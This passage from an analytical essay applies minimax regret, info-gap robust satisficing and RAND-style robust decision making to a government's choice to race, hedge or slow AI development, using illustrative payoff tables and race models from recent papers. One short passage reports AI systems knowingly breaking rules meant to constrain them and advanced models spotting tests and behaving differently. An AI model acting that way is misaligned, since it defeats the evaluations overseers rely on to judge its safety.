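The rule can also reject an improvement with only a small downside, because only the largest regret counts. The prepared version of Hedge, with a crash program ready to start, was worth 74, 54 and 35. Its largest regret is 16, in the column where the rival is behind, while plain Hedge's is 15. The rule therefore favours plain Hedge, even though the preparations gain 15 points against a stronger rival.

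Rennels and colleagues also ranked their policies by average regret, which made little difference to the result before 2050. It would make a difference in the table, where the average is 10 for plain Hedge and under 6 for the prepared version. But averaging assumes, without evidence, that the states are equally likely.

### How the menu changes the ranking

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change how the rule ranks the others. Suppose the decider and the rival could agree to a verifiable joint slowdown. Against a weak rival, this might be worth 70, because the decider gives up some of the benefits of a safe lead. It might be worth 90 against an equal, since neither side has to race, and 35 against a stronger rival, which keeps its lead but also slows down. These figures are also illustrative.

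| Action | Rival behind | Rival level | Rival ahead | Largest regret | Largest regret before |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Race | 40 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 40 |
| Hedge | 15 | 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| Slow | 0 | 55 | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Joint slowdown | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | – |

The rule now picks the joint slowdown, but Race and Slow have also swapped places in the ranking, although their payoffs haven't changed. The new option raises every regret in the middle column by 35 points. That column now decides the ranking of the other three actions, and Race is 10 points better than Slow there.

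This does no harm if the joint slowdown is available to the decider. It matters if the option stays on the list after the other government has refused inspections. If Hedge were also unavailable, officials following the old ranking would choose Race. But if they recalculated regret with only Race and Slow, they would choose Slow, whose largest regret is 25, compared with 40 for Race.

Adding an option can change the rule's choice even when that option ranks last. Suppose an adviser adds sabotage of the rival's data centres to the original three actions, and values it at 5 against a weak rival, 10 against an equal and 65 against a stronger one. Sabotage has a largest regret of 85, so the rule ranks it last. But adding it raises Hedge's largest regret to 45, while Race's stays at 40, so the rule switches from Hedge to Race. This cannot happen under maximin, because an action's worst outcome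 does not depend on which other actions are available.

Renou and Schlag do not find the problem disturbing. They cite experiments in which people's choices between two options also depended on what else was available, but these show only that the behaviour is common, not that a government should copy it. A better defence is that adding an option changes the regrets of the others only if it is the best in some state, so an official cannot alter their ranking by adding a plainly inferior decoy. Maximin has a different defect, which is that mixing each of two options with the same third one can reverse their ranking.

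Still, whoever draws up the options can strongly influence the result. A government that uses minimax regret should list only actions that it could and would take, and recalculate whenever one no longer qualifies. Sabotage belongs on the list only if leaders would order it. Leaving out a real option is just as misleading. If a verified slowdown is within reach, a list without it makes Hedge look ideal against an equal rival, when it is 35 points short of the best result.

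### When the unknown is the rival's choice

The columns so far describe the rival's strength. Renou and Schlag instead use the other player's possible actions as the states, and they do not require either player to be sure that the other is rational. In *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012), Hyafil and Boutilier leave the rival's type unknown but assume that each player correctly anticipates what every type would do.

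One of Renou and Schlag's games resembles a contest in which two players can hold back or push ahead. Each gets 3 if both hold back and −3 if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Holding back has a regret of 2 if the other player holds back, and pushing ahead has a regret of 3 if the other player pushes ahead. If the players can randomise, each minimises the largest expected regret by holding back 60 per cent of the time, so both push ahead 16 per cent of the time. Under maximin, both would always hold back because pushing ahead risks −3, so preparing for the worst is the more peaceful policy in this game.

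Their model of two firms competing on price gives the opposite result. Under maximin, as in the standard theory, both firms cut their prices to cost. Under minimax regret, a firm also counts the profit it loses by cutting too far. If each firm allows a 10 per cent chance that the other will behave unpredictably, the average price is about a quarter of the monopoly price. Worst-case reasoning therefore restrains competitors when they most fear a collision and makes them more aggressive when they most fear being undercut.

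Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, apply the regret calculation repeatedly. Their main example is the traveller's dilemma. An airline damages two travellers' identical luggage and lets each claim between $2 and $100. If the claims match, it pays each traveller that amount. Otherwise, the traveller with the lower claim gets that amount plus $2, and the other gets the same amount minus $2. Claiming $99 is better than matching a claim of $100, $98 is better than matching $99, and so on, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2.

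Someone who claims $2 when the other traveller claims $100 gets $4 but could have had $101, a regret of 97. Claims from $96 to $100 have a largest regret of only 3, and every lower claim does worse. In the second round, each traveller assumes the other will also stay in that range. A claim of $97 then has a largest regret of 2, while the others still have 3, so the procedure selects $97.

Halpern and Pass compare this with an experiment in which 51 members of the Game Theory Society submitted strategies. Of the 45 who named a single amount, 33 chose $95 or more and only three chose $2. A claim of $97 earned the most on average, $85.09, and a claim of $2 earned the least, $3.92.

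However, the claim that survives falls as the bonus rises, and once the bonus reaches $50, only the $2 claim is left. Players in another set of experiments also claimed less when the bonus was large. The bonus corresponds to the advantage of being slightly ahead in an AI race, so restraint is easier to sustain under uncertainty when that advantage is small.

Minimising regret does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who races never has any regret. Both players race, and if they play repeatedly, they race in every round. But Halpern and Pass point out that the result for repeated play depends on including a very strange opponent, one who starts by racing and then cooperates for as long as the other player races. If each player instead considers only opponents who cooperate in return for cooperation up to some round and race after that, both players cooperate until the last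 round, provided the game is long enough.

Minimising the largest regret can also turn out badly in games where both sides would hold back if they trusted each other. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, both players get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets −10 and the player who plays safe gets 0. The largest regret is 11 from cooperating and 10 from playing safe, so both play safe and each gets 1 instead of 10. If a player who cooperated alone got −8 instead of −10, the largest regret from cooperating would fall to 9 and both would cooperate. Early warning that the other side was cheating, or the ability to restart development quickly, could reduce the loss from cooperating alone.

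## The case for meeting a minimum standard across many possible rivals

Robust satisficing has a more modest aim than maximin or minimax regret. The decider chooses a result that would be good enough, then picks the action that would still achieve it if their beliefs about the rival were badly wrong.

The economist Herbert Simon wrote about satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they lack the time or knowledge to find the best option. They set a target, look at options one at a time and take the first that meets it, as someone selling a house might accept the first offer above a certain price. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, point out that robust satisficing also uses a target but involves no search, because all the options are known from the start. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend robust satisficing for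 cases where trying to maximise expected value may be self-deceptive.

The rule has two main versions. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory. It grew out of work on mechanical reliability, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. An engineer who doesn't know the exact load on a beam can still work out how far the load could exceed the estimate before the beam fails. At RAND, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making, which uses computer simulations to test plans against many possible futures.

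### How much error an action can absorb

An info-gap analysis needs a best estimate and a minimum standard. The analyst widens the range of states around the estimate and notes how far each action can go before its result might fall below the standard. That distance is the action's robustness:

robustness of a = the largest h for which: min over s in U(h) of v(a, s) ≥ m

Here m is the minimum standard, h is the size of the error, and U(h) is the set of states within that error of the estimate. When h is zero, the set contains only the estimate. The rule picks the action with the greatest robustness.

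Suppose the best estimate in the illustrative table is that the rival is behind. If that estimate could be off by one step, the rival could also be level, and if it could be off by two steps, the rival could also be ahead.

| Minimum standard | Race | Hedge | Slow | Most robust action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 steps | 1 step | 1 step | Race |
| 50 | 0 steps | 1 step | 0 steps | Hedge |
| 80 | Fails at the estimate | Fails at the estimate | 0 steps | Slow |

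With a standard of 25, only Race is good enough against a stronger rival, where it scores 30. With a standard of 50, Hedge is the best choice because it scores 55 against an equal rival, while Race and Slow meet the standard only against a weak one. Only Slow can meet a standard of 80, and only if the estimate is exactly right.

The payoffs and the estimate are the same in every row, but the recommended action changes from racing to slowing down as the standard rises. With linear interpolation between the columns, Race is the most robust action for standards from 20 to 37.5, Hedge from there to about 66, and Slow from there to 90. A decider who will settle for little can focus on the strong rival and so races, while one who insists on a very good result has to bet that the rival is weak and so slows down.

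The decision therefore depends heavily on the standard, and it is hard to say how to set it. Ben-Haim (2010), answering common questions about the theory, suggests a break-even return or a legal requirement. Governments have no comparable figure for AI. An official who wants a crash program could lower the standard until Race ranks first, much as an official using maximin could add a frightening rival to the list. One safeguard is to show leaders the most robust action at every standard, so they can see what they give up by setting a higher one.

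### When robustness means more weapons

Governments that want robustness can join an arms race rather than hold back from it, even though robustness sounds like a form of caution. Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) built a model of defence spending in which this happens, in *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*.

A government in the model divides the country's resources between consumption and two kinds of defence. High-tech defence, with precision weapons, satellites and small mobile units, keeps average losses low but can fail completely. Traditional defence, with large numbers of troops, tanks and artillery, leads to more deaths in most wars but is better at preventing extreme damage. More spending of either kind makes an attack less likely. If the government spends 10 per cent of its resources and splits the money equally, its best estimate is a 40.4 per cent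 chance of attack within the decade. An attack would then cause average losses equal to 35.7 per cent of annual consumption.

The government knows these estimates are unreliable, so it allows the chance of attack and the likelihood of each level of damage to differ from them by up to some fraction. It then looks for the budget that keeps welfare above a minimum across the widest range of such errors. The minimum reflects the largest loss of welfare, expressed as lost consumption, that the government will accept compared with the budget that would be best if the estimates were right.

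| Largest loss accepted | Error tolerated | High-tech defence | Traditional defence | Total defence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 14% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 30% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 12.2% |
| 15% | 47% | 6.8% | 8.7% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 67% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 19.2% |

The budget in the bottom row is three times the one in the top row, and about three-quarters of the increase goes to traditional forces. As in the payoff table, a lower standard goes with more arming. The government gives up some consumption to insure itself against estimates that are too optimistic. If the estimates are right, the largest budget leaves it worse off by the equivalent of only about 5 per cent of consumption.

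A government can gain some robustness by changing what it buys. With the budget fixed at 20 per cent of resources, a government that trusts its estimates spends 9.2 per cent on high-tech defence and 10.8 per cent on traditional forces. A government that wants robustness moves another 1.4 percentage points to traditional forces, which barely changes its expected welfare. An AI developer might similarly move staff from training the next model to protecting the current one, without building any faster.

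Ben-Gad and colleagues illustrate the danger of fragile defences with the Maginot line, the chain of forts that France built along its German border. France expected it to keep casualties low, and most of the forts repelled direct attacks in 1940. But the German army went around them through the Ardennes, which Marshal Pétain had declared impassable to tanks, and France surrendered within six weeks.

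Their other case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the US Army was partway through replacing heavy armour with lighter vehicles and better information. A battalion commander, Ernest Marcone, captured a bridge near Baghdad and heard that one Iraqi brigade was coming, but three arrived, with at least 5,000 soldiers against his 1,000. The information network had failed, but the old tanks still worked, and the Americans won.

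The model is a useful warning, but its numbers are illustrative and its adversary is unusually passive, since spending only deters it and never leads it to arm in reply. If the adversary did arm, some of the extra safety would disappear, and both countries would be poorer.

The result also depends on which errors the government worries about. The model includes only errors about the chance of an attack or the damage it would do, but a government building AI can also be wrong about the danger of its own haste. If racing were just 6 points worse than the payoff table shows, Race would no longer meet a standard of 25 against a stronger rival. A robustness analysis will tend to favour speed if it covers only mistakes about the rival, and restraint if it covers only mistakes about accidents.

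### Is it maximin after all?

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, info-gap theory's most persistent critic, proved in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) that the theory is a special case of Wald's maximin. Ben-Haim had presented it as radically different from all earlier ways of deciding under uncertainty.

The proof has the decider choose a size of error along with an action. The payoff equals the size of the error if the action meets the standard in the worst state within that error, and zero otherwise. With a standard of 50, choosing Hedge with an error of one step guarantees a payoff of 1. Choosing Hedge with an error of two steps guarantees only 0, because Hedge fails against a stronger rival. Race and Slow guarantee only 0 at either size. Maximin therefore selects Hedge with one step, as the info-gap rule does.

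Ben-Haim agrees that an observer can always describe robust satisficing as maximin by supposing that the decider believes in a suitable range of error. But real deciders can't adjust their beliefs to fit the description. To use maximin, they have to know how wrong they could be, whereas robust satisficing requires them to know what result they need. The two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose someone thinks the rival could be ahead. If they apply maximin to the original table, they choose Race. If they instead use robust satisficing and need at least 50, they choose Hedge, because no action yields 50 against a stronger rival and Hedge yields it in the other two cases.

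Both are right. Sniedovich's theorem concerns the form of the mathematics and undermines the claim that the theory is radically new. But it does not make the advice the same, and a government choosing between Race and Hedge will care more about the advice.

### The trouble with starting from an estimate

Sniedovich's other, more damaging objection is that the info-gap method tests actions mainly around the best estimate, which is likely to be substantially wrong under deep uncertainty. Sniedovich proved that adding more distant possibilities doesn't change an action's measured robustness, because the search stops where the action first fails. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* equates this measure with an older one, the radius of stability, which is also local.

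In one of Sniedovich's examples, an investor splits money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the investor expects the assets to return 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60 per cent into the first. If the estimates are 10 and 20, everything goes into the second asset, and if they are 20 and 10, everything goes into the first. Because the choice depends so heavily on the estimates, it offers little reassurance to an investor who has little idea what the assets will return.

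Ben-Haim replies that the range around the estimate usually has no outer limit, and that the analyst asks how wrong the estimate could be rather than assuming it is correct. He concedes that a different estimate will usually change the decision. His reply only partly answers the objection, because outcomes beyond the point where an action first falls below the standard still don't affect its robustness. With a standard of 50, the rule would still choose Hedge even if its score against a stronger rival fell from 20 to −1,000.

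The starting estimate matters in the payoff table too. If officials start by estimating that the rival is ahead, only Race meets a standard of 25, and no option meets a standard of 50. Two analysts who disagree about the rival's strength may therefore reach different recommendations using the same payoffs and standard, as they would if they calculated expected value with different probabilities.

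Ignoring distant possibilities has some benefit, however. Adding a rival too far ahead to catch switches the maximin choice from Race to Slow, but the info-gap choice stays at Race with a standard of 25 and at Hedge with a standard of 50. Officials can't change the info-gap result by adding an extreme case, although they can still change it by moving the estimate or the standard.

Sniedovich argues that the search is reliable only when the estimate it starts from is good enough that the uncertainty isn't severe, so nobody should rely on it under severe uncertainty. Officials judging a rival AI program are usually somewhere in between, because they can test the models it releases but not the ones it hides. They can reduce the problem by repeating the analysis from several starting estimates and distrusting any action that ranks best from only one of them.

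### Hidden probabilities

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine the version of robust satisficing that RAND's researchers use. This version favours plans that do acceptably well across a wide range of futures, without measuring how far those futures are from a single estimate. They worry mainly that judging how wide a range is may reintroduce probabilities.

The sabotage option from the discussion of minimax regret meets a standard of 50 only against a stronger rival, while Hedge meets it in the other two states. Calling Hedge more robust for that reason amounts to treating the three states as equally likely, an assumption that deep uncertainty rules out. The operational researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged in 1972 that their own measure of robustness was equivalent to assuming equal probabilities.

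Mogensen and Thorstad consider a defence for analysts who count probability distributions instead of states of the world. If the evidence is too vague to support any single distribution, then none of them is the true one, and measuring how many favour a plan is not the same as assigning them probabilities. They are unsure how persuasive this is, and they note that it can't help analysts who count states, as RAND's usually do, because exactly one state is real.

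The problem doesn't arise for the original three actions, because they all do worse as the rival gets stronger. The most robust action therefore succeeds wherever the others do. With a standard of 50, Hedge succeeds if the rival is behind or level, while Race and Slow succeed only if the rival is behind. Hedge is therefore at least as likely as the others to reach 50, whatever the probabilities. Ben-Haim cites more general theorems showing that, under certain conditions, raising an action's robustness also raises its chance of success.

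The option most likely to meet the standard can still have a lower expected value. With the probabilities used earlier (0.80, 0.15 and 0.05), Hedge has a 95 per cent chance of reaching 50, compared with 80 per cent for Slow, but its expected value is 69.25, compared with 77.50 for Slow. Choosing Hedge makes sense only if falling below 50 is much worse than the payoffs indicate, and a critic could reasonably say that the payoffs should then be changed to reflect this.

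### Why settle for good enough?

Someone could want robustness and still try to choose the best action. In the 1960s, Martin Starr proposed choosing the action that has the highest expected value under the largest share of possible probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which each distribution counts as one vote for the action that has the highest expected value under it. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which voters can support every candidate they find acceptable.

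Approval voting makes it harder for similar candidates to split the vote. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines taxes and subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer taxes alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy and each voter can choose only one option, the policy's supporters may split evenly, and taxes alone will win with 40 per cent. Under approval voting, most of those supporters would approve both versions. Policy options are easy to subdivide. A government could list five slightly different versions of Hedge, and a rule that counted only first choices might then pick Race.

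This advantage depends on a fixed standard. RAND's analysts often define an acceptable result as one with low regret, partly because leaders don't want to look foolish in hindsight. But an option's regret depends on the other options, which is why adding sabotage switched the minimax-regret choice from Hedge to Race. With a fixed standard of 50, adding sabotage doesn't change the info-gap choice, because sabotage fails against the weak rival that the estimate predicts.

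Mogensen and Thorstad also think a fixed standard suits catastrophic risks better. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but the regret would be zero. They don't fully endorse the approach, because other voting methods need no standard and may work even better.

Using catastrophe as the standard gives the number a clearer meaning, but small differences in where officials set it still matter. If they decide that anything below 25 is catastrophic, only Race avoids catastrophe in every column. If they set the threshold at 15, Hedge avoids it too, and they can choose Hedge because it does much better than Race against a weak or equal rival.

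### Plans that can change course

RAND's method, robust decision making, is more a way to improve the available options than a formula for choosing among them. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its purpose as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails, instead of following the usual practice of forecasting the future and then looking for a plan that suits the forecast.

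Decision-makers first agree on their goals, the available plans and the main uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model many times with different assumptions and record how each plan performs. They use statistical programs to find conditions that the failures share, such as high costs combined with slow growth. The planners use these conditions to revise the plan, and the analysts test it again.

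In an early application, Robalino and Lempert studied whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two in 1,611 possible futures. The combination did better than the tax alone if severe climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions about learning and economies of scale were both at least moderately likely. People who disagreed about those likelihoods could still see which of their disagreements affected the choice.

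There is little direct evidence that the method leads to better long-term decisions. As Mogensen and Thorstad observe, the tools are recent and the results of the decisions may take decades to appear. Existing studies mostly examine how people use the tools and what they think of them. A model of an AI race would also be much more speculative than a model of energy use, and running it a million times would not correct an assumption that every run shares.

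Even so, officials can benefit from looking for a plan's weak point without building a large model. Hedge meets a standard of 25 unless the rival is ahead, so it depends on the assumption that the rival is not ahead. Officials can prepare for that assumption to fail by choosing signposts, which are observable signs that it is failing, such as a jump in the rival's chip purchases or a released model that outperforms their own. They can also set triggers, the levels of evidence at which they will change course, and decide in advance what they will do.

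Hedge with a crash program ready to start is a plan of this kind. It was worth 74 against a weak rival, 54 against an equal and 35 against a stronger one. It meets a standard of 25 against all three rivals, as Race does, and a standard of 50 against the weak and equal rivals, as Hedge does. A decision-maker with this option no longer has to pick one of those standards and choose Race or Hedge accordingly.

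The plan scores 35 against a stronger rival only if the trigger works. Suppose that when it fails, the decider gets Hedge's 20 points, less 1 for preparing. The plan then averages at least 25 against a stronger rival if the crash program starts in time in at least three cases out of eight. If a false alarm starts the program against an equal and brings Race's 45 points, also less 1, the plan's average against an equal falls below 50 once false alarms occur more than 40 per cent of the time. On these illustrative figures, even a fairly unreliable trigger is worth having. But a more sensitive trigger produces more false alarms as well as catching more real threats, so officials need to decide before a crisis how much evidence is enough. During a crisis, those who want to race will be tempted to treat any sign as proof.

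## Which catastrophe counts as the worst case

So far, the columns of the payoff table have described only the rival's strength, so the worst case could only be a rival that was ahead. The worst case could also be a shared disaster. Suppose a fourth state in which advanced AI is much harder to control than the first three columns assume, and haste causes such a disaster. The new figures are illustrative, like the others.

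| Action | Rival behind | Rival level | Rival ahead | Haste causes disaster | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Race | 50 | 45 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Hedge | 75 | 55 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Slow | 90 | 35 | 5 | 60 | 5 | 25 |

Race scores 0 in the new column because it causes the disaster. Hedge scores 15 because its minimum of safety work is too little for such a hard problem. Slow scores 60 because it probably avoids the disaster but postpones many of AI's benefits.

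Maximin now picks Hedge instead of Race, and minimax regret picks Slow instead of Hedge, even though the rival is no weaker than before. Race used to meet a standard of 25 in every column, but now no action does.

The advice to assume the worst can support racing, slowing down, or hedging, depending on how it is applied. Deciders will race if they assume they face the strongest rival, slow down if they assume a disaster, and hedge if they use maximin.

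Regulators have faced this problem before. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle, which tell governments to act against possible harms without waiting for proof, lead "in no direction at all" because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk (Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*). Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what a decision-maker gives up to avoid it. Both questions can be answered even when nobody knows the probabilities. In the table, hedging instead of slowing down raises the lowest value from 5 to 15 but gives up 45 points if haste is disastrous, which is a poor trade if 15 is nearly as intolerable as 5.

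However, Slow scores 60 only if a reckless rival does not cause the disaster anyway. If that possibility brought Slow's score below 40, Hedge would again be the minimax-regret choice.

### Is defeat as bad as disaster?

Supporters of racing often regard losing to a rival as the worst catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote several of them in *Against racing to AGI*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". An essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". Supporters fear that an authoritarian state could use AI to make its rule permanent, in which case defeat would be as irreversible as extinction.

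Someone can also favour racing while accepting that a disaster would be worse than defeat, if defeat is more likely. The choice then depends on how much racing changes each risk. If racing cuts the chance of defeat by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of disaster by 4, it is worthwhile when a disaster is twice as bad as defeat, but not when it is three times as bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, though they don't rely on this.

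Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the disaster makes no difference. In Tan's model, two sides are close to deploying AGI, and whoever deploys first is the leader:

leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both sides suffer the same expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, where π is the chance that the AI is safe and D is the size of the loss. This term cancels out when a side compares leading with following, so leading is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large D is. Here V is the value of the prize, S is the follower's share of it and I is the cost of deploying. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to strike.

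But Tan's comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither side deploys. Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead if the decider waits, which is a worst-case assumption about the rival. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model for RAND, which Tan discusses, starts before the race, when both sides can still choose restraint. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two results are compatible, but to tell which one applies, a government has to know whether both sides can still choose restraint.

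### Selective pessimism

The cancellation also depends on both sides being equally safe. Tan considers a decider who trusts its own safety work more than the rival's. If the winner takes the whole prize, its reason to lead becomes:

leader's payoff − follower's payoff = π(self)V − I + D(π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose, for illustration, that the prize adds 100 to the decider's payoff, deploying subtracts 10 and a disaster subtracts 500. If both sides have a 50 per cent chance of building safe AI, leading is worth 40 more than following. If the decider puts its own chance at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50, the difference rises to 100. If it also thinks a disaster would subtract 5,000, the difference is 550, so a decider that thinks it is more likely than its rival to build safe AI has more reason to race the more it fears a disaster. But if it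 puts its own chance at 40 per cent, with the disaster again at 500, leading is worth 20 less than following.

A belief about one's own competence can therefore decide the matter, yet it rarely gets as much scrutiny as the rival's strength. Selective pessimism means assuming the worst about a rival but not about one's own safety work. Tan sees signs of it in the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. All of them have justified building quickly by the danger of leaving frontier AI to others, but they can't all be the safest, even though each could be right about the others.

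One argument for this optimism is that more capable models give safety researchers better systems to study and may do some of the research themselves, so slowing AI could slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models. They add that a technical solution would not stop a government from misusing AI or a frightened rival from starting a war.

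Recent evidence gives little reason for confidence that a developer's AI is safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite cases from 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. They also point out that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

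### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two self-interested states would stop racing towards superintelligence. Each state in their model either races or pauses. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, and its own program carries no risk of disaster. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI, which ruins both states.

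In Roussel and colleagues' race model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage (0 if the winner takes everything), and a disaster is worth −C. A disaster can be worse than total defeat in this model, whereas in earlier race models it could be at most as bad.

They find four kinds of outcome:

- In "Preemption", both states race.
- In "Trust", both pausing and both racing are stable.
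- In "Safe Harmony", both pause.
- In "Subversion", the leading state pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the weaker one races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas can be used to calculate how bad a disaster has to be. The thresholds below are illustrative calculations for two equally capable states, and the paper does not report them. The baseline uses the paper's 15 per cent risk and its lower level of uncertainty about the technology, and assumes that the winner takes everything.

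| Assumptions | C needed for a stable mutual pause | C needed to pause while the rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 per cent risk from racing | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 30 per cent risk from racing | 0.6 | 21 |

C is the drop in value from defeat to disaster, divided by the drop from victory to defeat. In the baseline, a mutual pause is stable if C is at least 1.6. Someone who thinks defeat is as bad as disaster sets C at 0 and races. Someone who thinks extinction is several times worse than defeat will pause if the rival does, but will pause alone only if C is about 9 or more.

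The bottom row looks strange because a greater danger from racing makes it harder to pause alone. The reason is that the model uses one number for both the risk of racing and the speed it gains, so a state that accepts a 30 per cent risk also gains twice the baseline boost. If the boost stayed at its baseline, a lone pause would make sense from a C of about 3. The result therefore depends on how much speed a developer gains by cutting safety, which nobody has measured well.

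The 15 per cent is also a judgment. Roussel and colleagues based it on expert surveys in which the median estimate for human extinction was often about 5 per cent, but many respondents saw a higher risk of disaster more broadly defined. These answers reflect researchers' beliefs about AI in general and don't measure how much danger a race adds.

Two of the model's simplifications matter especially for a decision-maker that can't see what its rival is doing. The model assumes that both states know which of them is ahead and by how much, although Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about this would make a pause easier to sustain. It also has no middle option like Hedge.

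Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite polls, open letters and the founding of government safety institutes. But public worry is a poor measure of how leaders weigh disaster against supremacy. President Trump was still saying in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe. Their affiliation is a reason to check the model's inputs, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

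A simpler model gives a similar result. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that nothing changes if neither side builds. If the rival pauses, building makes sense only when the chance of success times the value of winning exceeds the chance of disaster times its harm. A mutual pause is therefore stable when the risk of disaster is at least 10 per cent, if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, or at least 50 per cent if the two are equal in size.

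In the post's model, the severity of defeat does not affect this threshold, because nobody can lose to a rival that isn't building. It does affect the threshold in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a paused rival may still win. If the rival does build, the post's model favours building at any risk short of certain disaster, for the same reason as Tan's. A reader of the post objected that leaders may value victory far more than the model assumes, since superintelligence might let them live much longer.

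In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. In all these models, fear of disaster can support restraint, but usually only if each side has some assurance about the other.

### Losing, war and loss of control

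Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that races risks losing the race, provoking a war, and helping to create an AI that nobody controls.

Military AI raises the danger of war partly by shortening the time for decisions in a crisis, and a state that is falling behind may be tempted to automate its nuclear forces. AI is also hard to count, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. A state that thought its rival was about to gain decisive power might attack first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

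On control, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race takes time and people away from safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together. Aschenbrenner argues for a "healthy lead", in which the United States gets far enough ahead that it can give up some of its advantage to work on safety. Such a lead would raise Race's score in the disaster column of the payoff table. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the lead was secure, and that Washington might not choose to use the lead for safety.

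Of the three catastrophes, losing is the weakest argument against racing, because a country that goes slowly can lose too. The risk of losing counts against racing mainly if racing draws in a rival that would otherwise have held back. Rendall and colleagues believe that China is not yet visibly racing towards superintelligence, so they think an American sprint could prompt it to start.

The threat of war would add another column to the table, probably with another low score for Race. That score would affect the maximin result only if it was below 0, whereas an expected-value calculation would include both dangers.

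### What a case for racing has to establish

Defenders of racing often present their case as one claim about China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break it into several assumptions, and so does Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025). Together, their lists require a supporter of an American race to show that:

- AI could give one country decisive power over the others.
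- The United States could build such AI soon enough to justify the effort.
- Its security depends on which country gets that power first.
- A rival is racing already or is likely to.
- Racing is still the best choice after the rival has responded.

If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three. A supporter can fairly answer that a one-in-three chance of preventing permanent defeat is worth a lot. But the danger from haste does not depend on all five being true. Mateusz points out that AI might be able to wreck or take over a civilisation without giving any government reliable control over its enemies. Being much stronger is often not enough for control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

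*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind racing also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that wants to survive has a strong reason to stop the project by force. A system that powerful would also be dangerous if it escaped control, so anyone who cites AI's power as a reason to fear losing the race must also account for it when estimating the risk of an accident.

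The case for slowing down also requires that AI be hard to control, that haste make it harder, and that one country's restraint reduce the danger instead of handing the lead to someone more reckless. Critics of racing who assume that the rival will respond well are being selective too.

### Applying the same pessimism to every catastrophe

Decision-makers can guard against selective pessimism by applying the same standard to every catastrophe they might consider. If they consider a stronger rival merely because it is possible, they should consider a failure in their own safety work for the same reason.

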